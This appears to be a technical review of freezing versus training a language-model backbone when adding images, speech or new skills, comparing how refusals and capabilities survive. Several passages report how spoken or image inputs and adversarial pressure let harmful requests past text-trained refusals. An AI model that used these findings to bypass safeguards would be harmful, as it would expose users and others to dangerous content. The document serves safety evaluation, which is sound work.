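# Freezing or Unfreezing a Pretrained Backbone in Later Training Stages: Effects on Safety and Capability

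## Backbones, training stages and the ways to freeze or train them

A pretrained backbone is a large neural network that a developer trains once, at great expense, on broad data and then builds on in later rounds of training. It is usually a language model trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine how it turns an input into an output.

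Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text, including harmful text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good answers and refusals, and often on comparisons in which people or other models have marked the better of two replies. The result is an aligned backbone, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. The refusals depend on the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not on a separate filter that developers could remove before further training and restore afterwards, so training those weights again puts the refusals at some risk.

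Developers routinely train an aligned backbone further, and it may pass through several stages, each a period of training with its own data, objective and set of trainable weights. To add images or speech, the developer attaches an encoder, which turns a picture or a recording into vectors (lists of numbers), and a projector, a small trained network that converts those vectors into ones the language model can read. Other stages teach a field, such as programming or mathematics. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, ran two versions of such a stage for both fields, one on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages and one on roughly 100,000 questions with answers. A reasoning stage trains the model to write out long intermediate steps before it answers, typically by using worked solutions or rewarding correct results.

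Robot control is added late in training. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys vision-language-action models, which start as models that already handle images and text and are then fine-tuned to output motor commands alongside text or instead of it. If the underlying language model was aligned, it learned its refusals at least two stages earlier, from text alone.

### What freezing does

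A weight is frozen during a stage if the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts weights to reduce the training error, does not update it. The model still uses the weight in every computation. Unfreezing means letting the optimiser update weights that it skipped in an earlier stage.

Training computes a gradient, which gives, for each number in the network, the direction and rate at which the error would change if that number changed slightly. The calculation runs backwards, from the output to the input. Freezing a layer stops updates to its weights, but the gradient calculation can still pass through the layer to whatever feeds it.

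Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, built a system on this property and named it Frozen. They took a language model with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights), held it fixed, and trained an image encoder from scratch to turn each picture into a short sequence of vectors placed before the caption. Write θ for the language model's weights, φ for the encoder's, e for the vectors that the encoder produces and L for the error on the caption. Then

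∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂e) · (∂e/∂φ)

The factor ∂L/∂e depends on θ because e affects the caption only through the language model. The optimiser uses the product to update φ and leaves θ at its pretrained values. Over about three million image-caption pairs, the encoder learns to output vectors that make this particular language model produce the right caption.

A stop-gradient is a different device. *FineART* (2026), which presents a dataset and a model for two-armed robots, defines it as an operator that returns its input unchanged in the forward computation and counts as a constant in the backward one:

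sg(x) = x, but ∂sg(x)/∂x = 0

A gradient block lets signals pass forward through a network but stops gradients from passing back. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) put one between a pretrained backbone and an action expert. The action expert is a smaller network that reads the backbone's internal vectors and produces continuous movements. It starts from random weights, and they found that letting its gradients into the backbone slowed training and made the robot worse at following natural-language commands. With the block in place, the backbone learns instead by predicting robot actions written as discrete tokens, and it can train on ordinary image-and-text data at the same time.

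An "insulated" backbone's weights still change throughout the stage, so it is not frozen. Freezing holds weights fixed, whereas a stop-gradient blocks the error signal across one connection. A stop-gradient between Frozen's encoder and its language model would have left the encoder with nothing to learn from. Knowledge insulation doesn't guarantee that a robot model's backbone has kept its refusals, because the method blocks the error signal from one source but not from others.

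### Four regimes

Most recipes for a later stage fall under one of four regimes, though a recipe may move from one to another as training proceeds.

| Regime | What the optimiser may change | The original backbone weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, new modules outside it | A projector, an encoder or an output module | Identical, and each layer computes what it did before |
| Frozen weights, adapters inside | New modules within or between the backbone's layers | Identical in storage, but the running model computes something new |
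| Part of the backbone trainable | Selected layers, or selected kinds of weight | Different in the selected part |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight of the backbone | All open to change |

*Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, covers several of these cases with one formula. Let Θ be the pretrained parameters, Φ the parameters that the stage trains, D the data and L the error:

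Φ* = arg min L(D; {Θ, Φ}), minimising over Φ only

Φ may be newly added or a subset of Θ. The library groups both under parameter efficiency, but they differ in how the old behaviour can be recovered. Deleting a newly added Φ restores the earlier model, but when Φ is part of Θ, restoring that model requires a saved copy.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how the LLaVA model was trained in two stages that froze different sets of components. The first stage trained only the projector, a single matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs and kept the image encoder and language model frozen. The second stage trained the projector and the whole language model on 158,000 examples of instructions about images and kept only the image encoder frozen. Saying that LLaVA "uses a frozen backbone" is therefore true of the image encoder in both stages but of the language model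 only in the first, so claims about freezing need to specify the component and the stage.

An adapter is a small trained module added inside a network whose original weights stay frozen. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues introduced a design for language models in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019). Their adapter reduces a layer's output to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds it to the layer's output. It has almost no effect on the network when training begins. Houlsby and colleagues credit this arrangement with "perfect memory of previous tasks", which is right for their setting because each task has its own adapter and the system uses only that adapter for the task. But an assistant with a medical adapter still has that adapter switched on when it receives harmful requests, so freezing the original weights does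 not ensure that it will respond to them as it did before the adapter was added.

Some designs do not fit neatly into the table's categories. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) inserted new layers between the frozen layers of a language model so that the text can draw on an image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, calls these layers visual adapters, which fits their position, but they are not small. In *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues (2024) put the added parameters at roughly a quarter of the language model's size in the usual arrangement.

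Training part of the backbone can mean training the last few layers, only the bias terms (the constants that each layer adds), or some other selection. The right share is hard to guess. When Houlsby and colleagues varied the number of trainable top layers across 17 classification tasks, the best settings trained 52.9% of the network on average and scored 74.0, against 73.7 for full fine-tuning and 73.3 for adapters. Those gaps are small, and the tasks are easy by current standards. Full fine-tuning allows every backbone weight to change, but how far the weights move depends on the data, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

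### LoRA and its parameter count

The most widely used adapter is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Take one frozen weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and adds their product:

W' = W + BA

The inner dimension r is the rank. B starts at zero, so W' equals W at the outset and the stage begins from exactly the old behaviour. (Implementations usually multiply BA by a constant, and some papers, that of Biderman and colleagues among them, write the product as AB.)

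For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 parameters. LoRA at rank 16 trains 4096 × 16 in B and 16 × 4096 in A, a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count. This share grows in proportion to the rank, reaching 12.5% at rank 256 and 100% at rank 2048.

At rank 16, the product BA can shift the layer's output only within a space of at most 16 dimensions out of 4096. This limits how varied the change can be, but the formula doesn't limit how far the output moves within that space, so 0.78% doesn't measure how little the model can change. If refusing happened to depend on a few directions in that space, a low-rank update could alter it.

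Unlike older adapters, LoRA can be merged into the original weights after training. Since BA has the same shape as W, the developer can store W' = W + BA and run the model at its original speed, then subtract BA later to recover W. But an outsider who receives only W' cannot tell which weights were frozen or undo the training stage.

### How the methods developed

Early work froze weights to protect accuracy on small datasets. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) worried that training all layers at once would wipe out what a language model had learned. They proposed gradual unfreezing, which trains the last layer for one pass through the data, then adds the next layer down after each pass. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5, found that this schedule sped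 up training but slightly lowered performance on every task. Adapters, introduced the same year, came within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task. However, Hu and colleagues found that adapters slowed GPT-2 by 20 to 30% on single short inputs. LoRA removed that delay, and they reported that it matched or exceeded the quality of full fine-tuning. On the harder programming and mathematics data used by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA at its usual low ranks fell well short of full fine-tuning.

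In work with images, freezing the language model initially looked better for accuracy too. Frozen answered 29.5% of questions correctly on a visual question test for which it had no training examples, but only 24.0% when Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model. They attributed the drop to having far fewer captions than pretraining text. Flamingo, by Alayrac and colleagues, also kept the language model frozen and added a gate to each new layer. The gates start closed, so training begins with the language model's original behavior. Unfreezing the language model in a 3-billion-parameter version cut the overall score from 70.7 to 62.7. LLaVA instead trained the language model in its second stage. By 2024, Laurençon and colleagues described a common pattern in which developers first freeze the backbones and train the connecting parts, then unfreeze more later, using LoRA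 as a compromise where full unfreezing is unstable. These comparisons measured accuracy. Frozen's language model had only been pretrained on web text and had not been trained to refuse requests, so its success is weak evidence about aligned backbones.

### Measuring what a stage has done

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability or behaviour through later training. Biderman and colleagues measured it as the drop in average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. A model could keep its scores on all three tests and no longer refuse any harmful requests, so safety has to be measured separately.

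The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. If a test contains 200 such requests and the model gives harmful answers to 30, the rate is 15%. A lower rate is safer. A person or another model has to judge each answer, and rates from different test sets or judges are not directly comparable. For an aligned backbone, forgetting means that this rate is higher after the training stage than before it.

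A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so evaluations should also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (for example, how to kill a stalled process on a computer).

Replay data are examples of the old behaviour that a developer mixes into the data of a new training stage to counter forgetting. Alayrac and colleagues tried this with Flamingo by adding the language model's original training text, and found that freezing worked better. To preserve refusals, a developer would replay harmful requests paired with the refusals that the model should still give.

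Before starting a stage, a developer therefore has to decide which weights the stage may change and, at the same time, what must still be true of the model afterwards. The developer should decide which weights may change separately for the encoder, projector, adapters and layers of the backbone. The developer also needs to set limits on attack success and over-refusal, and list the abilities the model must keep, before anyone sees the results.

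## Adding images or speech while the language model stays frozen

A developer who wants an aligned language model to accept images or speech can keep all of its weights frozen and train only the parts that connect it to the new input. One common design, gated cross-attention, inserts new layers between the frozen ones to add image information to the model's representation of the text. Another, the projector design, supplies the image as a sequence of vectors in positions where word embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token, would otherwise go. Either design can also be used for speech.

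Both designs can preserve the model's text-only behaviour exactly. The model may still behave differently when an input contains an image or a recording, so developers have to test those cases.

### New layers between the frozen ones

Flamingo, the model by Alayrac and colleagues, is the standard example of gated cross-attention. An image encoder first turns the picture into a set of vectors, Z. The text passes through the language model as usual, and at certain points between the frozen layers it reaches a new one. There the vector h of each text token acts as a query. The new layer compares h with every vector in Z, weights those vectors by how well they match, and sums them. A gate scales the sum before the layer adds it to h:

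h' = h + tanh(g) · CrossAttention(h, Z)

The number g is trainable and starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the gate starts closed. As training moves g away from zero, image information begins to reach the text.

The gates make the start of training smooth, but they are open by the end, so they can't keep the text-only behaviour unchanged. The program can do that by skipping the new layers when there is no image. Without Z, a new layer has nothing to attend to, and skipping it at every depth gives h' = h, which leaves the original computation intact. The program has to skip the whole layer, because a new layer usually also includes a small feedforward network that acts on h alone and would change the answers if it still ran on text-only inputs.

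Meta followed the same plan for the vision version of its Llama 3 models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It added a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. Meta trained these layers together with the image encoder and did not update the language model, so that performance on text-only tasks would not change. The added layers have about 100 billion parameters in the version built on the 405-billion-parameter language model.

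### Image vectors in the place of words

A projector is far smaller. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe the design in two steps:

Z = P(E(x))

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer. The encoder E divides the image into patches and produces one vector per patch, so a 14 × 16 grid gives 224 vectors. The projector P converts each vector separately to the length that the language model f expects. The system then joins the converted vectors Z and the embeddings of the question's tokens, emb(q), into one sequence, from which f computes the probability of the answer. The language model has no separate components for images, so it processes the 224 vectors as it would 224 tokens of text.

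Training changes only the projector's weights, θ. Over N examples it minimises

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, qᵢ)

Training backpropagates the error through the frozen language model to the projector, as in the early system Frozen. The loss is low for any projector output that makes the language model produce the target answer, whether or not that output resembles a description of the picture.

### Why old inputs give old answers

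With no image, Z is empty and the equation reduces to p(a | q) = f(a | emb(q)). This is the original language model with its original weights, so every text prompt gets the same distribution over answers as before (apart from small rounding differences, which a change of hardware can also cause). The attack success rate and over-refusal rate on text-only requests therefore stay the same, and a developer needn't estimate them again. An auditor with access to the weights can check that the language model is unchanged by comparing them with the original weights, which is much easier than testing behaviour.

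The old faults survive too. If some phrasing of a harmful request got through before, it still gets through.

The guarantee covers only old inputs, meaning those the original model could have received in full, so it excludes some text requests. Suppose a user uploads a photograph and, three turns later, types an unrelated harmful request. The photograph's vectors are still in the sequence, and every later token can attend to them, so this is a new input. The same is true if the software supplies a blank picture whenever the user sends none, or adds a new system prompt that mentions images. To keep the guarantee, a text-only conversation has to reach the language model exactly as it did before the projector was added.

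### What fixed weights can do with new vectors

A text prompt reaches the language model as a sequence of embeddings from a fixed list, with one embedding per token in the vocabulary. Safety training used only such sequences. A projector can output any vector of the same dimension, including infinitely many that are not on the list. The language model will process these too, though nobody trained it to refuse or do anything else in particular when it receives them.

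Trained projectors do use this freedom. Lee and colleagues compared the image vectors entering the language model GLM-5.2 with every word embedding in its vocabulary. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The best match for an image vector averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same size, so by this measure the projector's output is almost no closer to words than noise is.

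Image vectors become more like text vectors in later layers. In the same model, the average image vector and the average text vector had a cosine of 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, found a similar progression in a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2b-it. They froze the model and an image encoder, and trained a linear projector between them. They followed the images through the model using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into a small number of features, each with a short description in words. Because the language model hadn't changed, they could use autoencoders that others had already trained for that family of models. The features matched the content of the images well only from about layer 18 of 26.

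The two studies differ over how early the language model has usable concepts. Lee and colleagues argue that the concepts are already present in the projector's output and that the layers above only translate them. They used a method that estimates how each internal vector would affect a word's final score. On pictures of a dog on grass, this method identified the dog's patches as "dog" from layer 12, well before a method that compares internal vectors directly with the output vocabulary. A simple classifier could also separate object from background almost perfectly in the projector's output. But the first method found no comparable early signal in the smaller Qwen3 models, so the result may not hold for frozen models in general.

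By the middle layers, the language model may represent a dangerous object in a photograph much as it represents the word for that object, in which case the refusals it learned from text can carry over to images. Or the image may supply enough information for a useful answer without producing the internal pattern that leads to a refusal. The architecture doesn't determine which happens, and the result may differ between projectors attached to the same frozen model.

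### A projector on a 743-billion-parameter model

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, a company preprint from Base Labs, describes the largest published example covered here. Lee and colleagues took an image encoder of about 400 million parameters from Kimi K2.6 and joined it to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They froze both and trained a projector of about 50 million parameters, roughly 0.007% of the language model's size. They did the same for Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters) and four Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters).

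Lee and colleagues started with the projector from the encoder's original language model rather than random weights. They fitted a linear map from that model's word embeddings to the new model's, using the tokens that both vocabularies share. The fit was poor (for the Qwen3 models it left 77 to 89% of the squared error), so it gave training only a rough starting point. They then used supervised training on 131,072 conversations about images, with questions and answers written by another model. The final stage was reinforcement learning on 16,384 mathematics problems shown as pictures, which rewarded the model's own attempts when they were correct. The text prompt only asked the model to solve the problem in the image, so the model had to read the picture to earn the reward.

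The main test was MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images. Each model was also scored on every test without the images, which shows how many questions it could answer from the text and general knowledge alone.

| Test | Random guessing | GLM-5.2 without images | GLM-5.2 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| BLINK, one image per question | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% |
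| BLINK, several images per question | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |

BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, two earlier systems that placed a small trained module between frozen networks, scored 34.0% and 27.6% on MMMU. Without any images, GLM-5.2 scores almost twice as high as BLIP-2. Much of the progress since then has come from the language model's knowledge, and the projector adds about eight points on MMMU. On MMMU-Pro, which was designed to be harder to answer without images, the images add 14.5 points. With images, Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 56.9%, almost the same as GLM-5.2. A projector trained by the same recipe for the newer GLM-5.3 raised accuracy from 41.85% to 62.89%.

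On BLINK's multi-image questions, which ask for comparisons that people find easy, seeing the images raised GLM-5.2's score by only 1.8 points. The scoring program could find no answer in 44.5% of its responses with images, compared with 1.7% without them. All the training examples had a single image, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability to compare images doesn't emerge from single-image training. Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 46.9% with images and 38.1% without, so the weakness with multiple images isn't equally severe in every frozen model.

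A small amount of training data can extend what the projector does. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained GLM-5.2's projector on 1,000 examples of one visual task at a time, combining each question's pictures into one image to avoid the multi-image problem. Accuracy on matching points between two pictures rose from 26.2% to 56.4%, and average accuracy on the other 13 BLINK tasks also rose slightly. Such a large change from so few examples, with the language model frozen, shows how strongly the incoming vectors affect what the model does.

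#### How the frozen model stopped reasoning

The projector learned to produce image vectors that made the frozen language model skip its reasoning, even when the evaluators switched the reasoning mode on. This unplanned result matters more for safety than the benchmark scores. It arose because every example in the supervised stage had an empty reasoning block (the marked part of a reply that holds the intermediate steps) followed directly by the answer.

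Lee and colleagues measured how often Qwen3 models still wrote out some reasoning after supervised training. The 4-billion-parameter model did so in 19% of its responses on MMMU-Pro and in none on BLINK's single-image tasks, and the 8-billion model in 26% and 8%. The larger models did so more often, at 81% and 58% for the 14-billion model and 62% and 80% for the 32-billion one. Reinforcement learning then restored the reasoning and raised the two smaller models' MMMU-Pro scores by more than five points, but the two larger models' scores hardly changed.

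The reward directly encouraged this recovery. Half of the reward depended on the response having a properly closed, non-empty reasoning block, and the other half on a correct answer. The projector therefore learned to suppress reasoning when the training examples lacked it, and to restore it when reasoning was rewarded. The language model's weights did not change in either case, so the same Qwen3 models would have reasoned as before on a text-only prompt.

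Refusal also shows in a model's first few words. If a projector's training data contain thousands of questions about images, each with a direct, helpful answer, training pushes the projector towards vectors that lead the frozen model straight to an answer. The projector's final layer adds the same constant vector to its output for every patch of every image, and training could turn that constant into something like a standing instruction to comply. Whether this happens in practice probably depends on how many of the training examples are refusals. Lee and colleagues ran no safety test, so their work doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 with images refuses as often as GLM-5.2 without them.

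They infer from the design that any behavioural guarantee trained into the projector is weak. Behaviour that a projector induces acts like an instruction in the prompt, so a stronger instruction arriving by the same channel can override it. Training the projector to trigger refusals while the language model stays frozen may well lower the attack success rate on ordinary requests, but it shouldn't be the only protection against someone trying to get around it.

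The study is also limited to one family of encoders, one training set and multiple-choice benchmarks, and most of its results come from a single run. Moderate noise or brightness changes made no clear difference to GLM-5.3's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, but severe noise cut it by about 21 points and extreme brightening by about 17. A safety test that uses only clean images might miss such failures.

### Refusal of spoken requests

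DeSTA2.5-Audio, which builds on Llama-3.1, allows a direct comparison of how a frozen language model responds to text and speech. According to Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, the language model stays frozen and receives the output of an audio interface together with an automatic transcript of the speech. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave DeSTA2.5-Audio the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a widely used collection, first as text and then in a synthetic voice. It failed to refuse 14 requests (2.69%) as text and 15 (2.88%) as neutral speech. Across six emotional tones of voice, the rate stayed between 1.73% and 3.97%.

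Refusals carried over almost as well as they could. But DeSTA is an easy case because the transcript gives the language model the harmful words as text, the form in which it learned to refuse them. The result is good evidence for freezing a language model and giving it a transcript, but much weaker evidence about using audio vectors alone.

The exact refusal rate is also uncertain. Foo and Lee measured 87% refusal of harmful speech for the same model, about ten points below what Feng and colleagues found. Both studies took most of their requests from AdvBench but did not use the same set. A difference of that size is a reason to trust comparisons within one study more than any single rate.

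In the simplest frozen design, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said and an unchanged language model answers the transcript, without receiving any audio vectors. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) also used AdvBench to compare such a pipeline with models that take in speech directly. The table shows refusal rates for four systems. Those from Feng and colleagues are converted from failure rates.

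| System | What happened to the language model | Refused as text | Refused as speech | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Frozen; receives audio vectors and a transcript | 97.3% | 97.1% | Feng and colleagues |
| Speech recogniser with Llama-3.1-8B | Unchanged; receives only a transcript | 96.5% | 98.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| LLaMA-Omni | Same starting model, tuned further | 98.5% | 11.4% | Chen and colleagues |
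| Qwen2-Audio | Not given | 96.7% | 96.7% | Chen and colleagues |

Testing a model's safety with text can reveal little about how it handles speech. LLaMA-Omni refused nearly every written request but failed to refuse almost nine in ten of the same requests when they were spoken. Some of those failures were probably misunderstandings, because the model scored close to guessing on spoken general knowledge questions and the study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a standard phrase such as an apology. Feng and colleagues measured both missing refusals and harmful answers in the audio model SALMONN 7B. It did not refuse 82.69% of neutral spoken requests, but a second model that judged the content found harmful answers to 34.23%. The lower figure, which measures harmful answers rather than missing refusals, is still far too high for release.

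Freezing doesn't explain the whole difference between the pipeline and LLaMA-Omni, because the two also differ in whether the language model sees a transcript. Freezing also isn't necessary for a model to refuse harmful speech well. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tested models regardless of how their developers had trained them, and without adversarial pressure, every open model refused more than 91% of harmful requests. Under adversarial pressure, refusal collapsed for both text and speech. Freezing doesn't help against such pressure, because the text refusals it preserves were already fragile.

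Freeze-Omni is another speech system of this kind. *SOVA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants, lists it by a title that describes its language model as frozen. Freeze-Omni refused 97.3% of spoken AdvBench requests, close to DeSTA's rate.

Foo and Lee investigated why refusals learned from text carry over to sound in five audio models, including DeSTA. They measured each model's tendency to refuse, based on the first token of its reply, then looked for the parts of the network that this tendency depended on. In all five models, it depended mainly on the middle and later layers of the language model and hardly at all on the parts of the audio interface that they tested. This fits the view that an audio model inherits its refusals from the text model inside it. Foo and Lee caution that their results don't show where the network computes a refusal. They also found that a change in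 the first-token tendency doesn't always change the reply that follows.

### Refusal of requests with images

There is less evidence for images, and the best-known study doesn't test freezing. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared three vision-language models with the language models they were built on. They asked 40 questions about prohibited activities, with and without jailbreak prompts, and labelled 1,800 responses by hand. All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than their language models did. LLaVA-1.5 produced 6% more harmful content than its backbone, Vicuna, without the jailbreak prompts and 27.5% more with them.

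None of the three models behind these results can serve as evidence about a frozen language model, though developers sometimes cite the results as a warning about adding images of any kind. Venhoff and colleagues describe LLaVA-1.5 as fine-tuned end to end, so its language model was not frozen. Pantazopoulos and colleagues report that the first stage of training for Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 trained only the connecting module. For the later stages, they say what was done with the image encoder but not what was done with the language model.

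The experiment's design raises a second difficulty. Every question to a vision-language model came with an image, either a relevant one or a plain white one that stood in for text alone. A white image still produces vectors, so the comparison changed both the weights and the input. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute the harm to forgetting during training, which is plausible for LLaVA-1.5, but their results would look much the same if the text refusals were intact and the presence of an image disrupted them. They acknowledge that they did not test the models without any image. A frozen model would not need that test, because without an image it must match its backbone, so any rise in harmful answers would have to come from the new input.

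*One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a released model with Meta's cross-attention design, on requests where the danger lay mainly in the image and requests where it lay mainly in the text. In English, the model gave unsafe answers to 21.83% of the image-based requests and 5.08% of the text-based ones. This gap would be expected if the model had learned its refusals from text and they applied only partly to images.

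The comparison can't establish that, however. Both sets of requests included an image, but the requests themselves were different, so the picture-based ones may have been harder to recognise as harmful. A similar gap also appeared in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model in the study with a different design. Averaged over six languages, Llama gave unsafe answers 9.4 percentage points more often when the danger was in the picture, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so 9.3 points more often, though it had almost no gap in English alone. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one aligned language model on the same images, one with its weights frozen and the other with them unfrozen, and then give both copies the same harmful requests with and without pictures.

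### When to keep the language model frozen

Freezing suits a developer who wants to add images or speech to a deployed text model without repeating the demanding safety evaluation it has already passed. The text results remain valid as long as text-only conversations reach the model unchanged. Removing the new module restores the old system, which helps if a fault appears after release. However, each module is specific to one language model. Lee and colleagues trained a separate projector for GLM-5.3, and a developer who replaces the language model every few months should budget for training a new module each time.

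For voice assistants, the safest approach is to give the frozen model a transcript. When only the words matter, a speech recogniser in front of an unchanged model may be enough. In tests by Chen and colleagues, this pipeline also did better on general questions than every open model that took in speech directly, by more than 20 points overall. A transcript leaves out tone of voice, background sounds and the speaker's identity, so an application that needs them will need audio vectors as well.

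Developers should expect more work with images. A frozen language model with a projector can answer questions about single pictures, documents and charts. Tasks that compare several images or need visual skills absent from the training data may require unfreezing the model, which risks harming its behaviour on text. Harmful requests in images need separate tests, and the projector's training data should include examples of refusing them. Since a projector can influence the model no more strongly than a prompt can, a system open to hostile users should also have a separate filter that checks the image and the answer.

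## What freezing costs in capability

A frozen language model keeps its text behaviour but learns nothing from the new data, so the modules around it have to learn whatever a new task requires. The clearest way to measure the resulting loss in capability is to train the same model twice on the same data, once with the language model frozen and once with it trainable. Results from published comparisons of this kind vary widely. In some, freezing causes no measurable loss, while in others the frozen model hardly works at all.

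### One vision model trained both ways

*NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of vision-language models from NVIDIA. One of them, NVLM-X, passes image information to the language model through ten gated cross-attention layers, much as Flamingo does. Dai and colleagues trained only the new modules in the first stage. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning on a large mixture of questions about images, they trained two versions, one with the language model frozen and one with it trainable. They did this at two model sizes and kept the image encoder frozen throughout.

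| Test | Content | 34B frozen | 34B unfrozen | 72B frozen | 72B unfrozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (out of 1,000) | Printed and handwritten text | 696 | 802 | 722 | 828 |
| AI2D | School science diagrams | 72.4 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 84.2 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 74.4 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 73.2 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 82.9 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 72.4 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 80.2 |
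| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 51.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| MMMU (validation) | University-level questions | 51.6 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 57.4 |
| RealWorldQA | Physical scenes | 63.4 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| VQAv2 | Everyday photographs | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 85.2 |

At 72 billion parameters, freezing cost 106 points on OCRBench and between 4 and 8 points on the other tests that involve reading. It cost 3 or 4 points on mathematics and university questions, and almost nothing on photographs. On all five reading tests the frozen 72B model scored below the unfrozen 34B one, so a language model of twice the size did not make up for freezing. (The two sizes use language models from different developers, and Dai and colleagues did not tune the smaller version carefully.)

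Dai and colleagues attribute the loss to the need to adapt quickly to tasks and instructions that were absent from the language model's text-only training. That need applies to every row of the table, so it can't explain the gap between documents and photographs. The gap probably comes from how much detail the new layers have to pass to the language model. A question about a photograph usually depends on one or two things, such as which animal is on the sofa, and the language model already has a concept for each. Reading an invoice requires the exact characters in the right order and the position of each number under its column heading. The new layers have to deliver all of that in a form the frozen model can already use.

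*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) gives this explanation some indirect support. It added vision to a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and compared an image encoder trained from scratch with MetaCLIP, an encoder pretrained to match images with captions. MetaCLIP did worse, mostly on reading, charts and questions about visual detail. The paper's hypothesis is that caption matching misses fine detail, so the language model has to reshape the encoder's output. A frozen language model can't do this. But the experiment didn't freeze the language model, so the link to NVLM's losses is an inference.

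Part of the unfrozen model's lead in the table may come from practice on particular datasets, since NVLM's fine-tuning data included the training questions for VQAv2, DocVQA, ChartQA, TextVQA and AI2D. All three NVLM designs score between 85.2 and 85.4 on VQAv2 at the larger size, which suggests that the test has little room left to show a loss. RealWorldQA is better evidence that freezing loses little on photographs, since its gap is also under a point and its questions don't appear among the listed training sets.

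Frozen models don't all lose the same amount on document tasks. Meta's vision version of Llama 3, with a frozen 70-billion-parameter language model, scored 92.2 on DocVQA, far above the unfrozen NVLM-X and about level with NVLM-D (92.6), which feeds image vectors straight into a trainable language model. Meta trained its image encoder together with the cross-attention layers, whereas NVIDIA kept its encoder frozen. A trainable encoder may therefore recover some of what a frozen language model can't learn, though the training data also differed.

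The evidence is mixed on whether training an already strong encoder improves capability. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which presents a model for searching across text, images and sound, reports large gains on multimodal tasks from training a strong image encoder. Dai and colleagues found that training the encoder during the first stage helped when the encoder was weak, but brought only marginal gains after they switched to a powerful one.

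### What the unfrozen models did to text skills

The same paper compares several vision-language models with the language models they started from. The scores below are averages over four text-only tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Model | Language model in training | Backbone's score | Score afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-V 70B | Frozen | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0 |
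| VILA-1.5 40B | Trained | 54.8 | 47.9 | −6.9 |
| InternVL-2-Llama3-76B | Trained | 76.6 | 69.9 | −6.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | Trained | 79.8 | 73.5 | −6.3 |
| NVLM-X 72B | Trained, with curated text data | 79.8 | 82.3 | +2.5 |
| NVLM-D 72B | Trained, with curated text data | 79.8 | 84.1 | +4.3 |

The zero for Llama 3-V follows from its design. Meta had not yet released the weights, and the entry repeats the scores of the original language model.

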